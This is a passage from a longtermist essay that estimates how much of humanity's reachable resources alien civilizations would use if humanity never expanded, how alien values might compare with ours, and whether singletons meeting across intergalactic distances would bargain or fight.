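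The full calculation has the same structure. Finnveden estimates that there are about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets from which a civilization travelling at 80% of the speed of light could already have arrived. Call this number *N*, and let *f* be the fraction of such planets that produce an expanding civilization. The probability that none has arrived is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, or approximately e^(−*Nf*). The number of copies of us grows in proportion to *f*. If every order of magnitude of *f* was about equally plausible beforehand, the weight is proportional to

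*f* × e^(−*Nf*),

which is highest at *f* = 1/*N*, or about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. In other words, the weighting favours a universe in which we should have expected about one visitor by now. Finnveden's own simulation, with a more detailed prior, puts the peak at 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the median at 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. The prior hardly matters as long as it takes common life seriously, because the copies and the empty sky pin the answer down from both sides.

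He then simulates how civilizations spread. At the median value of *f*, probes from Earth arrive first at only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and others would take nearly all of that anyway. Averaged over all values of *f*, Earth gets 5% of its reachable space, and others would otherwise have taken 64% of what it gets. The share others would have taken is lower on average than at the median because Earth gets the most space when other civilizations are rare, which is also when nobody else would have taken it.

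Finnveden got shares between 50% and 80% with other reasonable settings. In a later discussion of the work, he gave a wider range of 30% to 95%. One of his main doubts was whether intergalactic travel is possible. If it isn't, vast numbers of civilizations may be confined to their own solar systems, and neither our existence nor the empty sky would be surprising. SIA gives this possibility a lot of weight. Finnveden sets it aside because humanity then couldn't affect the distant future much either.

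### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook (2022), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, rebuilt the model with uncertainty about all the main inputs, including the number of hard steps, the habitability of long-lived planets and the fraction of civilizations that become grabby. His central prior has a median of about one civilization at our level per observable universe, before accounting for the effect of expansion on later arrivals. He then ran the same model under different rules:

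| Rule | Other grabby civilizations in our future |
|---|---|
| SSA, with observers in not-yet-grabby civilizations as the reference class | about 85% confident that there are none |
| SIA | almost certain that there are many |
| Copy-weighting, for someone who cares about total welfare | act as if almost certain, with around 40 per affectable universe |
| Copy-weighting, for someone who cares about average welfare | act as if there are most likely none |

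Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA, which makes the SSA result awkward for them. They assume at least a few hard steps and don't rule out long-lived planets, so they need a deadline to make humanity typical. Cook also gives some weight to worlds with fewer hard steps and no habitable planets around long-lived stars. Humanity is typical in those worlds even if nobody else ever expands, and this explanation ends up more probable than a deadline. If someone is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, neighbours are likely even under SSA.

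*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* cites both studies for the expectation that aliens will eventually colonize our corner of the universe if humanity doesn't. Cook's results support this only under some of the rules. (The replication also makes crowding look milder than the 2021 paper did, since 40 civilizations per affectable universe is far below the 700 or more implied by the earlier figures.)

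How much weight someone puts on total resources also matters. In Cook's simulation, the world that best explains our observations has about 7,000 grabby civilizations per observable universe, and one from Earth would get about 0.1% of our future light cone. In his account, someone who cares about total welfare would instead bet on a world with only about 150. A civilization from Earth would get 31% of the light cone there, so more depends on what we do, even though fewer copies of us exist.

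### Riché's 84%

Maxime Riché brought these results together in a series of posts. *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) estimates how much of humanity's potential resources other space-faring civilizations would recover if humanity never expanded. His best guess is 84% or more. He based this on Finnveden's model, which he considers the most conservative informed estimate, and Cook's, which he considers the best available, and ran no new simulations.

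To combine possible worlds with different densities of civilizations, he weights each one by how much depends on our decision there. In the version behind the 84%, the weight is

probability of the world × number of our exact copies × resources each copy's civilization would get.

The overall replacement share is the average of the shares in the individual worlds, using these weights.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the number of copies matters. Suppose the A-singleton initially considers two worlds equally likely. In the empty world, it gets all 100 units in its region, and no one else would have used them if it hadn't existed. In the crowded world, it gets 20 units before it runs into neighbours, who would have taken all 20 in its absence. Civilizations are more common in the crowded world, so that world contains 50 copies of the singleton for every one in the empty world.

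If the singleton ignores its copies, the two worlds have weights of 100 and 20, and the share is 20/120, or about 17%. If it counts them, the second weight becomes 50 × 20 = 1,000, and the share is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. The share within each world is the same in both calculations.

Riché's results show the same pattern:

| Weighting | Using Finnveden's model | Using Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
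| Own civilization only | probably below 1% | probably below 50% |
| Exact copies, ignoring resources | probably slightly above 64% | 90% |
| Exact copies, including resources | 64% | 84% |

The 64% figure comes directly from Finnveden. For the 84% figure, Riché measured areas on one of Cook's published graphs and found that about 16% of humanity's resources would go unused without humanity (he estimated 18% by eye). If the share is 84%, the A-singleton's expansion brings only 16 of its 100 units into use that would otherwise go unused, compared with 36 if the share is 64%.

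He says "or more" partly because Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years. If humanity died out and other complex life survived, another species might build a civilization and use the same galaxies after a fairly short delay. This would raise the share even if neighbouring civilizations are extremely rare. But resources would decay in the meantime, since many stars will burn out before a later arrival can use them. Riché roughly guesses that decay would reduce what others recover by about 6%, which lowers 84% to 79%. Because the conservative estimate is 64% and the adjustments go in both directions, 84% is better read as the middle of a wide range than as a minimum.

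### Causal reasoning and rare civilizations

Riché says the large shares depend on only a weak form of evidential decision theory. An agent has to count the effects of its exact copies as well as its own, but needn't assume any link with agents who merely resemble it. The world also has to be large enough to contain exact copies. The first row of the table applies to a pure causal decision theorist.

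That row mostly reflects the choice of priors. Finnveden assumed a median of one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, deliberately choosing an absurdly low number to show that his conclusion holds even then. Without any weighting by copies, nothing offsets this choice, so the share almost automatically falls below 1%. Cook's more moderate prior gives an upper bound of 50%.

The low figures for this share require both causal decision theory and a rejection of SIA. A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA believes that crowded worlds are more probable, because they contain more observers in our situation. Multiplying those probabilities by the resources at stake gives the same weights as before, and so the same 64% or 84%.

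The 84% means different things on the two routes. Under SIA, it is a prediction about the resources humanity would have used. For someone who rejects SIA but weights by copies, it is only a guide to betting. They may think humanity is probably alone and still act as if it has neighbours, because the worlds with neighbours contain many more copies making the same decision.

If civilizations are rare, with far fewer than one per reachable region, the share is close to zero under every decision theory, because nobody else is there to take the resources. Copies only affect how seriously to take this possibility. If the A-singleton starts 99% confident in the empty world, the weights become 99 and 10, and the share falls to about 9% even with the copies counted. But a ratio of 50 copies to one is small compared with Finnveden's 10¹⁰ to one. At Finnveden's ratio, even 99.9999% confidence in the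 empty world would leave a share of more than 99%. Keeping the share low requires either extraordinary confidence that the world is empty or a reason that also applies to crowded worlds, such as a physical obstacle to travel between galaxies.

Riché expects the share to rise further if our decisions are linked to a broader group than exact copies, since crowded worlds then count for even more. But a broader group could also have the opposite effect, because it might include the neighbours who would replace us. Exact copies are so far apart that they never compete for the same galaxies. If humanity's decision not to expand is evidence that half of these neighbours will also stay home, some of the resources they would have recovered will go unused. Riché defines a separate measure for what a whole group of linked civilizations adds, and with broad links that measure matters more than the 84%.

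## How much other civilizations' achievements are worth by one's own values

If the replacement share is 84% and the A-singleton never expands, its neighbours will eventually use 84 of its 100 units of resources. How bad this is depends on what the neighbours do with those resources. If they also hold A, they would produce most of what the singleton would have produced, but if they produce something it abhors, the result would be worse than an empty galaxy.

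Let *R* be the resources a civilization would use if it expanded, *v* the value it would create per unit, *s* the replacement share, and *w* the value others would create per unit of the resources they took over. Both *v* and *w* measure value by the first civilization's standards. Expanding creates *R* × *v*. If the civilization never expands, others create *s* × *R* × *w* with what it left behind, so the value lost is

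*R* × (*v* − *s* × *w*).

With *s* = 0.84, the loss looks like this:

| Value others create per unit (*w*) | Value lost, as a share of *Rv* |
|---|---|
| 1.19 × *v* | about 0% |
| *v* | 16% |
| half of *v* | 58% |
| nothing | 100% |
| minus half of *v* | 142% |

In the running example, suppose that each unit of resources spent on A yields one unit of value, without the diminishing returns assumed earlier. If half the neighbours hold A and half hold B, their 84 units yield 42 units of value from A on average, and the A-singleton loses 58. If the A-singleton instead infers from its own values that 82% of its neighbours hold A, as in the earlier example with a common prior, it loses only 31.

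The average used to calculate *w* must weight each civilization by the resources it controls, rather than count all civilizations equally. A hundred kind civilizations that each take one galaxy matter less than one cruel civilization that takes a million.

### The case for similar value

Riché calls the claim that *w* is close to *v* the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025), he starts from the mediocrity principle, which implies that if nothing we know distinguishes humanity from other space-faring civilizations, we should expect all of them to create about the same value per unit of resources. We know a few things about humanity, but very little about how a founding species' traits affect what its descendants do billions of years later. So he thinks even a clear difference between founding species should change the estimate only slightly.

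As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a civilization's founding values still decide how it uses its resources in the far future. If they do, a civilization from Earth creates 1 unit of value per unit of resources by our standards, and an alien one creates none. In the other 95% of cases, ancestry makes no difference, and both create 0.5 on average. Then *v* is 0.525 and *w* is 0.475, or about 90% of *v*. This result depends on the average in those other cases. If that average is 0.01 instead of 0.5, *w* is only about 16% of *v*, and the loss rises from 24% to 87%.

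So ignorance about the far future brings *w* close to *v* only if civilizations that have drifted from their founding values still tend to produce outcomes that are fairly good by our values. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses "easy eutopia" for the view that a wide variety of futures would come close to the best one, even if nobody aimed for it carefully. Someone who rejects that view, as the essay's title suggests one should, has much less reason to accept Riché's argument from uncertainty.

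He also argues that the civilizations that end up with most of the resources are much less varied than aliens in general, because they won a long series of competitions. Most of them probably descend from whichever form of life produces space-faring civilizations fastest, which he thinks is life based on carbon and water. They come from planets that stayed habitable for billions of years, and from social species that could accumulate culture. Within each species, the richest regions, the most inventive states and the most successful technology companies gain most of the influence. He suggests that the people who shape Earth's space-faring future may be the 10 most influential people in AI, or perhaps the top 10,000.

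Some of the pressures that shape a civilization's values should be the same everywhere. Evolution tends to attach pleasure to food and safety, and suffering to hunger and injury. Large projects need some way to punish free riders. Anyone who delegates work needs agents who are honest, or at least accountable.

These pressures explain abilities and rules of cooperation better than they explain what anyone ultimately wants. A society can prize honesty among its members and not care about the pain of outsiders. Riché's examples of the later races all come from Earth, where we know who won. He also presents only the case for similarity.

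He guesses that other civilizations would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit as humanity. He gives a 50% chance that the true figure is between 90% and 105%, and an 80% chance that it is between 25% and 200%. Never expanding would lose 79% of *Rv* if the figure were 25%, but gain 68% if it were 200%, because expanding would then take resources from civilizations that make better use of them.

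### Human values as the standard

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect *w* to be lower than *v*. They point out that if humanity dies out, another species from Earth, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might colonize space instead. They admit that we can only guess whether other civilizations would be more or less compassionate than ours. But they want the future to satisfy the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. These preferences probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share them than aliens are.

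Some people who read a draft of the article expected that their preferences, after reflection, would not depend on anything specifically human. The argument gives them no reason to prefer humans. For everyone else, it supports preferring humans but doesn't show how strongly. Suppose someone is 80% confident that all advanced civilizations would converge on the same values after enough thought, and thinks that otherwise only humans would arrive at the right ones. Then *w* is 80% of *v*, and the loss is 33%, about twice what it would be if convergence were certain.

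Riché's conclusions are meant for people who are impartial between species. He has suggested that if you value something only because humans value it, then to be impartial you should also value things only because aliens value them. This would bring *w* close to *v* almost by definition. But the A-singleton has no reason to accept it, because it wants A, not whatever its neighbours want.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that powerful agents will mostly want things that we like or are neutral about, and will very rarely want exactly what we consider bad. They make this argument about future agents in general, but it seems to apply to aliens too, which suggests that *w* is at least not negative. The argument is weakest for harm that nobody wants for its own sake. They note that people built factory farms because they like meat, not because they want animals to suffer.

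It isn't clear that humans would do better by our own values than the average civilization. Riché quotes several opinions in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks humans are probably more compassionate than a random alien civilization, but he also worries that minds designed by our descendants would suffer in more of the ways we recognize as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and some animals, but have also committed genocides and rapidly expanded factory farming. He expects no robust answer, since we have seen only one species that might colonize space.

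If someone mainly wants to prevent suffering, even *v* may be negative, but they might still want humanity to expand. If *v* is −1 and *w* is −2, others would produce −1.68 for each unit of resources we left behind, which is worse than the −1 we would produce ourselves. Partly for this reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that preventing extinction looks considerably better on such views than it does at first.

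In a 2022 essay written with Rob Bensinger, the AI researcher Nate Soares roughly estimated how good the future would be if a random alien species that had kept control of its own AI took over all the space humanity could otherwise reach. His best guess was that this would be much better than an empty universe, and that conscious, sadistic aliens are fairly rare. He also guessed, without much confidence, that the alien future would be orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans who never built superintelligence.

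Part of the reason is that the aliens may not be conscious. Soares gave odds of 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are sentient, assuming he isn't hugely mistaken about consciousness. He put the chance of such a mistake at about a quarter. Suppose these odds applied to each neighbour, and that sentient neighbours created as much value as we would while the others created none. Then *w* would be between a quarter and a third of *v*, and the loss would be between 72% and 79%.

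Soares also guessed that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend. So *w* has to include the machines that replaced their makers. If humanity went on indefinitely without building superintelligence, he put a 50% chance on evolved aliens eventually overpowering humanity, 30% on misaligned AI built by aliens doing so, and 20% on humanity keeping its part of the universe. He called all these numbers unstable, and they are best read as a description of his views.

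The same risk lowers *v*. Soares was pessimistic about humanity's chances of controlling its own AI, and thought that failure would probably be much worse than a takeover by random aliens. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of succeeding and would then create 1 unit of value per unit of resources, whereas aliens succeed two thirds of the time but create only 0.15 units. If failures are worth nothing, *v* and *w* are both 0.1. So someone could think that human values are far better than alien ones and still agree with Riché about the averages.

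According to a commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about aliens because he thinks human kindness depended on so many accidents that aliens are unlikely to have developed it. The commenter suggests a 5% chance that they did. If only kind civilizations create anything of value, and our descendants are certain to be kind, the loss is about 96%.

### What expansion selects for

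In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Jim Buhler argues that we can narrow down alien values by asking which values help a civilization spread. He doesn't think this is harder than modeling how far aliens have spread.

Buhler compares two groups competing for space. Both value pleasure, but the first also dislikes suffering, while the second dislikes nothing. If expanding as fast as possible would cause some suffering for every 10 units of value it creates, the first group has a reason to slow down and look for safer methods, while the second can go ahead at once. He expects the second group to control more of the universe over time, both within a civilization and in competition between civilizations.

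Buhler thinks the first group could expand now and postpone some decisions that affect suffering, such as how to design happy minds, but not all of them. A civilization has to prepare for conflict with others before it meets them, and it can't go back and prevent suffering in the machines that did the colonizing.

If Buhler is right, the largest civilizations will care little about suffering whether they descend from humans or aliens. Selection would then bring *w* closer to *v*, but partly by lowering *v*. Humans might still be more likely than aliens to create things like pleasure, because sentience may not be common among expanding civilizations. Buhler is deeply uncertain how strong the selection effect is.

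The pressure to expand quickly may be fairly weak between civilizations. Ignoring the expansion of space, if a civilization waited a million years before expanding at half the speed of light, its border with an equally fast neighbour would be about 250,000 light years closer to home. In the grabby aliens model, those borders are hundreds of millions of light years from home, so a civilization that spent a million years thinking would lose very little territory. It would lose more by permanently travelling more slowly. If two neighbours start together and one is 10% slower, the slower one's border is about 5% closer to home, and if this happens on every side, its territory shrinks by about 15%.

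Within a civilization, a short delay could be decisive, because a rival faction might claim the nearby stars first. But a singleton that forms before its civilization spreads can prevent this race. Its values then depend on how it came to power rather than on which colonists were fastest.

### Existence or quality

Riché combines the high replacement share with similar values to get the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, that whether humanity ever creates a space-faring civilization makes little difference to the value of the universe. He multiplies the 84% by a cautious 90% for *w* relative to *v* and rounds the result to 75%. Preventing extinction would then have only a quarter of the long-term value it would have in an otherwise empty universe.

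His model for comparing priorities gives a space-faring civilization from Earth a value of 1 if it has good values and can act on them, and 0 otherwise. His optimistic scenario implies a 75% chance that humanity expands and a 67% chance that expansion, if it happens, turns out well. Expansion therefore has an expected value of 0.67. If humanity doesn't expand, other civilizations create 75% of that value, or 0.5.

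In an empty universe, raising the chance of expansion by one percentage point would add 0.0067 to expected value. If other civilizations are around to use the resources, it adds only 0.0017. Raising the chance that an expanding humanity turns out well by one point adds 0.0075 in either case. A point of quality is therefore worth slightly more than a point of expansion in an empty universe, and about four and a half times as much when others are present. If a point of expansion takes a tenth as much effort as a point of quality, working on expansion is still the better use of effort.

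In the model, a failed civilization also does harm by expanding. If its goals are worthless (*v* is zero), the formula gives −0.84 × *Rw*, because the civilization keeps better neighbours out. Riché therefore suggests giving early AI systems an active desire not to colonize space, which their makers could remove later if the systems turned out to be controllable.

How far extinction should move down the list depends on both *w* and the replacement share, *s*. Riché quotes an exchange in which the philosopher William MacAskill said one could reasonably put a 90% chance on aliens settling the systems we would have settled, and expect them to create similar value. Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. If we are alone, *s* is zero, and extinction loses all the value at stake, regardless of what aliens value.

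In practice, it is also hard to separate ensuring that civilization survives from improving its quality. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that many efforts to prevent extinction also make smaller catastrophes less likely, and that these catastrophes might set civilization on a worse course even if humanity recovered. Such efforts often also promote peace and international coordination, which helps people develop dangerous technology carefully. Projects with these benefits keep much of their value even if Riché is right.

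The case for working on quality does not depend on aliens existing. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that we may live through moments of lock-in, when a distribution of power or set of values becomes effectively permanent, and that improving how those moments go could be worth more than preventing catastrophes. A singleton could be one of the institutions locked in.

Some readers rejected Riché's conclusion because they have some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. If the best futures are far better than middling ones, that control could matter a great deal. Suppose a typical civilization creates 1 unit of value per unit of resources and the best create 10. If people who share our values could give humanity an extra 10% chance of being among the best, *v* would rise from 1 to 1.9. With *w* still at 1, extinction would then mean losing 56% of *Rv* instead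 of 16%.

This reply works only if our efforts are unusual. Alien civilizations presumably have reformers too, and if they want what we want, their successes are already part of *w*. But we can't make their efforts succeed, and we can work on our own. So unequal control is mainly a reason to improve humanity's future, which is what Riché recommends. It also makes survival more valuable to anyone who expects that work to go better here than elsewhere, since nobody can improve a civilization that has died out.

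### Hanson on what remains in our hands

Robin Hanson, the economist who led the work on grabby aliens, draws a similar conclusion in *What Is At Stake?*. He thinks aliens will fill the universe within about a billion years, so the universe's future value can't depend entirely on us. Humanity still controls what its descendants experience before they meet aliens, which he estimates will happen in about a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. Because resources decay, aliens who arrive later couldn't make up for much of what was missed in that time.

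Hanson thinks we should try to become worthy of emulation about as much as we try to survive. There may be hundreds of alien civilizations or more, and after contact ours could change what they do by offering a way of life worth copying or by forcing one on them.

The loss formula leaves out this influence, which could be the largest term, because it assumes that our expansion changes only who uses *R* and not what others do with everything else. If 500 neighbours each had as many resources as we did, raising the value they create per unit by 0.2% of *v* would add as much value as we could create with all our own resources. Lowering it by the same amount, for example by drawing them into a war, would cancel out the value we create ourselves.

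## What happens when two singletons come into contact

In the grabby aliens model, an expanding civilization typically meets another a few hundred million to two billion years after it starts expanding. Its colonies will have been far apart for nearly all that time. If they no longer act together, nobody can make a deal for the whole civilization, and the other civilization has to deal with each colony separately.

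### Staying one agent across the stars

Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a colony on one edge would wait 200,000 years for a reply from the other. An exchange with the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would take five million years. No capital could govern by sending orders over such distances. On the largest scales, the expansion of space would eventually prevent one part of a civilization from even telling the others that it had gone to war, as Anders Sandberg, who studies the very long-range future, points out in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*.

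A singleton could instead send its decision-maker with the ships. Bostrom counts widely shared values as a single agency, so colonies that all pursue the same goals could qualify as a singleton without communicating. Carl Shulman, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), argues that machines could keep their goals stable for long enough. Living things introduce errors every time they reproduce, but computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude less likely.

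Error correction protects the wording of a goal, but two colonies with perfect copies of it can still come to interpret it differently. After ten million years of separate research, they might disagree about which machines are conscious, and would then act differently on the goal "prevent suffering". The founders could fix in advance how colonies must settle such questions, but then later colonies couldn't correct the founders' mistakes.

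They would also have to do this before the colonists leave, or soon afterwards. A faster ship that leaves later can overtake a slow one, so slow early ships are less of a problem. At 1% of the speed of light, a ship takes 1,000 years to reach a star ten light years away. A ship that leaves 900 years later at half the speed of light arrives 80 years before it.

### Races for empty space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled space colonization in which nobody coordinates the colonies. "Seeds" land at oases such as stars, grow into colonies, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps the site. Colonies differ in their values and are free to act on them. After enough generations, the frontier consists of descendants of the fastest colonists, regardless of what the founders wanted.

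If a colony has gathered resources *R*, each seed costs *C*, and one in *A* seeds survives the trip, the colony founds

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies on average. Suppose *G* is 2 at the frontier. Some colonies could then launch sooner, with fewer resources, and still leave descendants further ahead. Others would do the same until *G* fell to 1. At a stable frontier, therefore, only one seed from each colony succeeds on average, and the colony has spent everything else on seeds that die on the way.

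Selection also strongly favours tough seeds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, one in a million survives if seeds can penetrate twice as far, and one in a thousand if they can penetrate twice as far again. (Each doubling takes the square root of the odds.)

In Hanson's model, colonists use the resources that support fast growth, leave those that support only slower growth, and move on quickly, so the region behind the frontier could contain vast unused resources and look quiet. In later work, Hanson (2008) says that how our descendants treat these resources depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and a singleton is the extreme case of strong coordination.

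Shulman thinks that even without coordination, the race would do less damage than this suggests. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast as the Locusts and start making happy people once there is nothing left to claim. Their probes need only an extra instruction, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall 0.01 light years behind, and random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

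The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends before a tiny handicap has time to matter. If there were endless space to claim, the handicap would eventually be decisive. Hanson replied in the comments that this argument works if colonists are patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else first, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Shulman seems right about machines that keep their goals, so much of the disagreement depends on how often goals change on the way.

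Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates what speed costs. If a civilization turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them, with perfect conversion of matter into energy, the probes reach

*v* = *c* × √(1 − *f*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. If half the resources go into probes, they travel at 87% of the speed of light. If a tenth does, they travel at 99.5%, but there are only a fifth as many.

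When two groups start from the same place with the same technology, the richer one reaches every target first, because it can match each of its rival's probes with a slightly faster one. The poorer group might send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets, but if the richer group knows about this, it can do the same and still arrive first. Only secrecy, luck or a common speed limit helps the poorer group. Dust in space may impose such a limit, because at high enough speeds a single grain can destroy a probe.

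It can also be rational to start late, because over a billion light years at close to the speed of light, an increase in speed of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Selection also has fewer generations in which to act than in Hanson's model, because Sandberg's probes travel directly to distant galaxies instead of making many short hops.

### Why a deal should beat a war

Once the empty space is gone, each singleton can grow only by taking space from the other. The account of war between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) applies well to this situation. It starts from the fact that war causes losses on both sides. Two sides who could foresee the outcome would do better to agree on it at once and avoid those losses, so an explanation of war has to identify what prevents them from agreeing.

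He represents whatever they are fighting over as a total of 1. State A wins a war with probability *p* and gets everything, and the war costs the two states *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, measured on the same scale. If neither side cares about risk for its own sake, war is worth *p* − *c*ᴬ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ to B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share is anywhere between

*p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ.

The width of this range is the combined cost of the war, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal.

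In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight over it, with equal chances of winning. The fight is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If they dislike risk, the range of splits they both prefer is wider.

Suppose an A-singleton and a B-singleton from the running example meet. Each has a region of 100 units and the same square-root returns as before, so each gets 10 if left alone.

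A war with even odds destroys 20% of all resources, leaving 80 units in each region, and the winner takes both regions. The winner gets 2√80, or about 17.9, and the loser gets nothing, so each side's expected value from war is about 8.9. If they leave each other alone, each side gets √100, or 10. If they share both regions, spending 50 units in each region on each side's values, each side gets 2√50, or about 14.1.

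The gain from sharing depends entirely on diminishing returns. If each unit of resources always yields one unit of value, war still destroys a fifth of everything, but sharing is no better than being left alone. Both are worth 100 to each side, because 50 units in each of two regions are worth as much as 100 in one.

| Expected value for each side | Diminishing returns | Linear returns |
|---|---|---|
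| Left alone | 10 | 100 |
| War with even odds | 8.9 | 80 |
| Both regions shared evenly | 14.1 | 100 |

Singletons with linear values have one other way to gain, which is to divide material by what it is best suited to produce. Suppose one singleton values A, the other values B, and each has a region with 100 units of material. In each region, half the material yields 2 units of A or 1 of B per unit, and the other half yields 1 of A or 2 of B. Alone, each singleton gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 units of what it values. If each uses the material that suits it in both regions, each gets 100 × 2 = 200.

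Peace may also require a concession when one side is stronger. If A would win 60% of the time, war is worth 10.7 to A, which is more than the 10 it gets alone. But a small concession from B is enough to keep the peace. If B gives A one of its 100 units, A gets 10 + √1 = 11, and B still gets √99, or about 9.95. With linear returns, A wouldn't attack at 60% odds even without a concession, because war is worth 96 to it and peace 100. At 70% odds, war is worth 112 to A, so B has to hand over at least 12 units.

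### How bargaining fails

Fearon finds three ways rational states could fail to reach the deal. The first is private information. If both people in his example were certain they would win, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Two rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds, so a disagreement like this means at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. Neither can simply take the other's word about its strength, because each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal.

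Distance adds to this problem because a singleton that studies a rival 2.5 million light years away sees it as it was 2.5 million years ago and can't see what it has built since. Superintelligences might predict each other well enough to make up for the delay, but a singleton that can predict its rival can also work out what the rival is looking for and hide it.

Still, if the gain from cooperation is big enough, both sides can prefer sharing even when they are very overconfident about winning. In the running example, sharing evenly gives each side 14.1, and a certain victory is worth 17.9, so both prefer sharing as long as neither rates its chances of winning above 79%. With linear returns, the limit is 62.5%, and if both sides are more confident than that, no division of the total of 200 can give each what it expects from fighting.

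The second obstacle is the inability to make binding promises. A rising power might promise to leave its neighbour alone, but both know that it could break the promise once it is strong enough, so the neighbour may attack while it still can. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power are the common source of such problems. These shifts can come from an advantage to striking first, or from a dispute over something that affects who would win the next war, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

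Ordinary trade between galaxies faces similar problems. *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations* summarizes a talk in which Sandberg said that shipping costs rule out most trade in raw materials, so distant civilizations would mainly exchange information or services. They can't act simultaneously, so one has to go first. A civilization that sends a valuable design across 2.5 million light years has to wait at least five million years to find out whether it will get anything in return.

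The third obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon considers this less plausible, because the parties can add a payment, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia dons who apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell shows that even an indivisible prize leaves a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

Singletons can easily divide galaxies, but some conflicts over values may seem harder to settle. Sandberg suggests that a civilization devoted only to reducing suffering might want to take resources from neighbours whose way of life causes pain. The neighbours could still agree to cause less pain in exchange for territory. A deal is impossible only if they refuse whatever they are offered, or if the first civilization can't check that they have kept the agreement.

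Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because other people bear the costs. A singleton has one decision-maker, so it looks more like his idealized state than any real government does. But a singleton can be a dictatorship, and a dictator who doesn't mind losing a thousand colonies might count the cost of war as nearly zero. The range of acceptable deals would then be only about as wide as the other side's cost of war. If both sides had such rulers, the range would almost vanish.

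### Attack and defence over long distances

How often war would be worthwhile depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Sandberg concludes that war is unlikely at some scales but not at others. In orbit around Earth, everything is close together and moves fast, so missiles and debris would be extremely dangerous. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. As travel between stars improves, solar systems might become easy to attack again, but crossing a galaxy may take too long. At the largest scales, the expansion of space favours the defender.

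The researcher Beren Millidge analyses war between whole galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), though he warns that he isn't a physicist. An attacker has the best chance against a neighbouring galaxy, about as far away as Andromeda is from us. Known physics seems to allow three kinds of weapon.

Lasers give no warning because no signal can arrive before the beam. If an attacker could coordinate collectors around stars all over its galaxy, it might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target. Breaking Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in roughly a thousandth of a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star or a planet on a predictable orbit, but not a habitat that has been changing course at random for those five million years.

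Fast projectiles can steer towards a target as they approach, but they are slower than light. Over a distance of 2.5 million light-years, one that travels at 90% of the speed of light arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss, without destroying it, by using a laser to push it slightly sideways early enough. This takes far less energy than the attacker used to launch it.

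Invasion fleets seem the least promising. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that an invader can't count on finding anything at the destination to slow it down, so it has to carry fuel for braking and use more energy to accelerate that fuel. By Sandberg's rocket formula, a fusion-powered ship cruising at half the speed of light needs a total mass of about 100 times its payload just to stop. At 87% of the speed of light, it needs about 64,000 times its payload. A ship with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into light would need less than four times its payload at the higher speed. The exhaust would also make the fleet visible for thousands of years, and whatever survived would face the industry of an entire galaxy.

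To exploit these advantages, a defender would have to move its population in advance from planets into billions of mobile habitats, which would be somewhat less energy efficient, and build sensors far outside its galaxy. It would also need to find and destroy any self-replicating machines that got past its defenses. A civilization crowded around a few stars would lack this protection, and one confined to a single planet would be even more vulnerable.

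Defenders can also destroy whatever the attacker came for. Sandberg assumes in his model that nobody invades for resources, because a civilization that can turn matter into energy can burn its resources before an invader takes them. The invader then loses the resources it used to get there. As in Fearon's account, this deters only attackers who want the resources for themselves, not those who mainly want to deprive the defender of them.

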